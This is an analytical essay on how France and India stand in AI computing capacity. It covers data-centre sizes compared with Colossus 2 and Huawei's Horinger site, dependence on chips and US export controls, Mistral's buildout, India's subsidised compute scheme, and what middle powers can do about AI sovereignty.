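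TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025) gives much higher figures, with 2.4 million H100-equivalents for France and 1.2 million for India. It also gives the United States 39.7 million, more than twice the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts worldwide. The ranking must therefore include a great deal of capacity that companies have planned but not built.

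World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, a country has to more than triple its AI computing every year to keep its share. France's total data centre capacity grew by 21% in 2024. AI computing can grow much faster than that as newer chips replace older ones, but France would still need to fill several very large sites to keep its share.

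### Horinger and Colossus 2

China's position shows that money and electricity can do little without good chips. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with Colossus 2, a site in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. The figures below come from its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026).

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
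| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| H100-equivalents per MW | about 480 | about 1,180 |
| Projected computing | 141,000 in early 2028 | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Colossus 2's Nvidia chips get about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt as Horinger's Huawei chips.

France and India can buy better chips than China can. If Nebius fills its 240 MW site at Béthune with chips like those in Memphis, the site will have around 200,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as Horinger in China has now. China as a whole is still far ahead of France because it has many more sites. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counts three Chinese sites among the 60 or so largest that Epoch AI tracked in July, but some Chinese sites are probably missing from the list.

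The largest AI data centres are soon overtaken by larger ones. Epoch AI estimates that the current largest by power, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, draws 1,037 MW. The power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. SoftBank's 1 GW campus at Le Bosquel would be among the largest in the world if it opened today, but if that trend continues, the largest site will draw about 6 GW by the end of 2028, before the campus is likely to be finished.

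A country doesn't need to be a great power to host one of the largest AI data centres. The fifth-largest on Epoch AI's list is a 473 MW site in Johor, Malaysia, which is larger than any AI data centre known to be running in France or India.

### Who controls the chips?

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips, and neither France nor India has a factory that could replace TSMC. Tata's chip plant at Dholera, in Gujarat, is designed for processes of 28 nanometres and older, while TSMC makes Nvidia's current chips on a 4-nanometre process, according to Techzine.

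India does have about a fifth of the world's chip design engineers, by the government's usual estimate, but most of them work for foreign companies. In *AI supply chain country report*, a Cambridge study of 47 countries and territories, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between activities that take place in a country and those that belong to companies based there. They warn that neither gives a government control by itself. The same distinction applies to foreign-owned data centres, so a large number of sites in France or India is weak evidence of the government's influence over AI.

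Chinese chips are not a realistic substitute at this scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. This is because, without foreign supplies, Huawei would have about one-eleventh of Nvidia's usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and Nvidia would get about nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Chinese companies would want most of Huawei's output for themselves.

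### What American export rules allow

France and India can currently import Nvidia's chips without much difficulty, but India's access depends on an American decision not to enforce a rule. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, gave France and 17 other close allies almost unrestricted access but limited how much computing power a large middle group of countries, including India, could import. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

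A year later, parts of the rule remained in the regulations. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026), the American export control agency, said it was still not enforcing the licence requirements based on a chip's destination. It does enforce a separate requirement based on the buyer's nationality, under which a company whose ultimate parent is in China needs an American licence for advanced chips wherever it installs them, including in Dunkirk or Mumbai.

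The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) traces that requirement to November 2023, before the Diffusion Rule. It adds that data centres which received such chips without a licence may keep using them "until further notice". That is lenient, but it means American officials claim a say over machines already running in other countries.

Chinese companies had been able to rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). A developer in France or India would therefore need American approval to fill a large site with Nvidia chips for a Chinese AI laboratory.

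The rule does little immediate harm to either country. SoftBank is looking for American and European tenants, and India has limited its dealings with Chinese technology companies since the border clashes of 2020. But India wants to export computing, and Chinese laboratories have been important customers for data centres elsewhere in Asia, so the rule removes some potential demand. It also sets a precedent for the United States using its control of chips to decide whom a foreign data centre may serve.

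### Clouds and models

Most companies rent AI computing, so they also depend on cloud providers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

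The most capable models are American too, and in June 2026 Anthropic's customers everywhere lost access to two of them after an order from the US government. Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, reduce this risk. Their developers publish the trained model, so a company can download it and run it on its own servers, where nobody can withdraw it.

In August, Mistral said its platform would also run models from other developers, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai (Mistral AI, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, 2026). A European customer can then use a Chinese model on American chips in a French data centre. The customer's data stays with Mistral, and no supplier can switch the model off, but the customer would still depend on Z.ai or another developer for a better model.

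### What France has: Mistral

Mistral is one of the few companies outside the United States and China that develop general-purpose AI models and also build their own data centres. In May 2026 it had 1,000 employees and was aiming for €1 billion of revenue that year, according to VentureBeat (2026). By September its investors were mentioning a target of $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of the year, Howcroft and Landauro report. That target is easier to meet because annual recurring revenue is the latest month's subscription revenue multiplied by twelve, not the amount earned during the year.

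Mistral's computing is still modest:

| Site | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris | 40 to 44 MW | training models since early 2026 |
| Les Ulis, south of Paris | 10 MW | opening planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Borlänge, Sweden | not stated | in development through 2027 |
| All sites, 2027 target | 200 MW | |
| All sites, 2030 target | up to 1 GW | |

Techzine gives a later date for Bruyères-le-Châtel, the second half of 2026. The two dates probably refer to different batches of chips, since Mistral AI's *AI Cloud* says the first chips were serving customers by March. The loan Mistral took out that month pays for 13,800 newer Nvidia chips, equivalent to roughly 35,000 H100s, or about one-thirtieth of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

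Mistral plans to spend €4 billion on data centres, which is close to what 200 MW should cost, but a gigawatt would cost about €26 billion on Epoch AI's estimates. In September Mistral raised €3 billion from investors led by Samsung, and Euronews (2026) reports that much of it will go on data centres. Mistral still has to find most of the money it needs for 2030.

Mistral is trying to raise money by selling computing capacity it has not yet built. Customers commit for about five years, with no early exit. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) names the first five: the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM, and the French state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts. Lenders can assess these commitments, and SoftBank has announced nothing similar for its French sites.

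The orders are weaker evidence of demand than they look. ASML also led Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025, as Stanciuc points out, so it has reasons to buy that other companies don't. The French state is both a customer, through Caisse des Dépôts, and a lender, through Bpifrance. Nobody has published the size of the five commitments.

Microsoft could matter more than any of them. In July it agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. The deal should help Mistral build faster, but Microsoft's cloud will presumably use some of the capacity that Europeans hoped would free them from American providers.

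### What India has: the IndiaAI Mission

India has no company like Mistral, so the government has tried to make computing cheap for many small developers. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (€990 million) over five years, a little under half of it for computing. The mission's whole budget is less than half of what one state, Andhra Pradesh, has promised Google's project.

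Indian cloud companies such as Yotta and E2E Networks bid to supply the chips, which the government doesn't own. The mission pays up to 40% of the price for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. Users pay an average of about 65 rupees (€0.62) an hour per chip, around a third or less of the usual commercial price. The mission had about 38,000 chips available at the Delhi summit in February 2026, when Vaishnaw said it would add another 20,000.

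If all 38,000 chips were as powerful as an H100, they would make up 0.2% of the world total in the AI Index, about the same as Mistral's new chips. The scheme divides that capacity into small shares. Its largest early award went to Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, which got 4,096 H100s for six months to train a model. Colossus 2 could do the same work in about 16 hours.

At the Delhi summit, Sarvam presented two models trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented a 17-billion-parameter model. Both groups concentrate on Indian languages, in which foreign developers have had less reason to invest. These models can't match the best American ones on hard reasoning or programming, but they are still useful for simpler tasks, such as answering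 a farmer's question about crop insurance in Marathi.

The subsidy is a sensible use of a small budget because it reaches people who could not otherwise afford to train a model. It won't create a competitor to OpenAI, because a successful start-up will quickly outgrow its allocation. It will then have to rent from Amazon, Google or Microsoft at commercial prices, or find an Indian company with a very large cluster. Reliance's site at Jamnagar could eventually provide one.

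### What can a middle power do?

France and India have so far relied mainly on hosting foreign companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that hosting could serve a strategic purpose as part of a "compute coalition" of democracies. They think the American lead is fragile because grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly limit building in the United States, while China is trying to catch up and the Gulf states are offering energy and capital. France's surplus electricity would be valuable to such a coalition.

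American companies, however, haven't yet needed to go abroad on any scale. The American share of new computing rose to 78% in early 2026, whereas it would be falling if those limits were already pushing companies out. Their spending may also slow. Epoch AI calculated in June that the five largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure would soon exceed their operating cash flow. A company that has to borrow for every new site will probably cut foreign sites first, unless they serve local customers, as Amazon's do in India.

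Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wants Europe to build its own capacity because AI is "too strategic to be left in the hands of a few". Many governments agree. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from an American security think tank, tracks 185 sovereign AI projects, 59% of them for infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers. Governments want jobs and investment, systems that reflect their languages, and less dependence on the United States or China.

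*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that middle powers will struggle to make credible bids for technological sovereignty. That is plainly right for chips, but less convincing for models and data centres, where Mistral and Sarvam have shown that a country can keep some ability of its own without leading the field. Hospitals and tax offices need a supplier that nobody abroad can cut off, and 50 MW of data-centre capacity could serve a great many of them.

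Countries could also pool their efforts. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute has urged India to work with other middle powers, and Rhodium thinks the combined size of allied markets may matter more than national self-sufficiency. Europe 2031 describes how this might work in the European Union. Countries would build data centres in places with suitable power, such as the Nordic countries, France and Iberia, and try to raise Europe's share of world computing from 5% to 15% by 2031.

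Pooling capacity is slow, and every government wants the sites on its own territory. Even if Europe had decided to pool in 2026, most of the new capacity would arrive only in 2030 or 2031. A larger group that included India would also face differences in law and income, but its members could still buy together. Fifteen governments ordering chips or cloud services on common terms, including a promise from suppliers not to cut them off, would have more bargaining power with Nvidia or Microsoft than any one of them would alone.

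The remaining option is to bargain with both the United States and China. India has more practice at this than France, since it belongs to the BRICS group with China but also joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative in February 2026. The strategy is weakest on chips, where American control is tightest and China has little to offer. India cannot credibly threaten to buy Huawei's chips if Huawei cannot supply them. China does offer good open-weight models, which already give customers an alternative to American ones.

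The bargaining power France and India do have comes mostly before construction. A company that needs 1 GW of electricity soon may accept conditions to get it, such as reserving some computing capacity for local users or guaranteeing service during a political dispute. Once the company has its permits and grid connection, the government has much less to offer. The government can bargain again when the chips need replacing after several years, but the company could then install the new ones elsewhere.

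France has used this opportunity only a little, through the share of the Fouju campus reserved for Mistral. The campus's first phase is worth €8 billion of the planned €50 billion, according to Data Center Map. India gave up its most obvious opportunity in August, when it stopped approving foreign cloud companies individually for the tax exemption. Both governments could ask for more, particularly from companies that want to serve the local market anyway, without losing many investors.

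### What have France and India done together?

Modi and Macron agreed on a joint roadmap for AI in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. It covered research, start-ups, shared principles and the safe use of AI. Ten Indian start-ups were to join Station F, a large business incubator in Paris. Both countries supported Current AI, a foundation launched at the summit with $400 million to develop AI in the public interest.

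A year later Macron travelled to India for the Delhi summit. The two leaders upgraded relations to a "special global strategic partnership" and opened a Franco-Indian year of innovation in Mumbai. They also launched an Indo-French centre for AI in health at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi, with French partners including Sorbonne University.

These are worthwhile but small projects. By early December 2026 the two governments had announced no shared data centre, joint purchase of chips or jointly trained model. A shared computing programme would make some sense, since France has spare low-carbon electricity and India has far more engineers. Using data centres in northern France to train a model for Indian languages would be technically easy. But each government wants data centres on its own territory, and India would be paying for sites in France while offering foreigners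 a tax holiday to build in India.

Companies may do more than the roadmap to bring the two countries closer. Capgemini, a French company with more than half its employees in India, is one of the first five buyers of future capacity from Mistral, France's most important AI company. If Capgemini's engineers in Bengaluru and Mumbai build services for European clients on Mistral's models, they will be among the models' main users.
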